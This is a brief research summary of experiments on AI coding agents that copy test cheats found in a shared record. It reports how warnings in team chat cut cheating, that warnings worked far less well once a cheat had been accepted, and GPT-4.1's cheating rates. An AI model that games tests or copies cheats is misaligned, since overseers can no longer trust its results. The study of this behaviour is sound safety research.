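An honest agent can reduce the spread of cheating by warning its team early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning in the team chat lowered the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a larger team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two. The same kind of note had almost no effect when it appeared in the record beside an honest agent's program instead of in the chat.

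Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record was purely informational lowered its cheating rate from 86% to 80%, while a note admitting that the test was faulty lowered it to 44%.

Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, so that the record never lists a cheat as approved. The experiments did not test this proposal, or whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.
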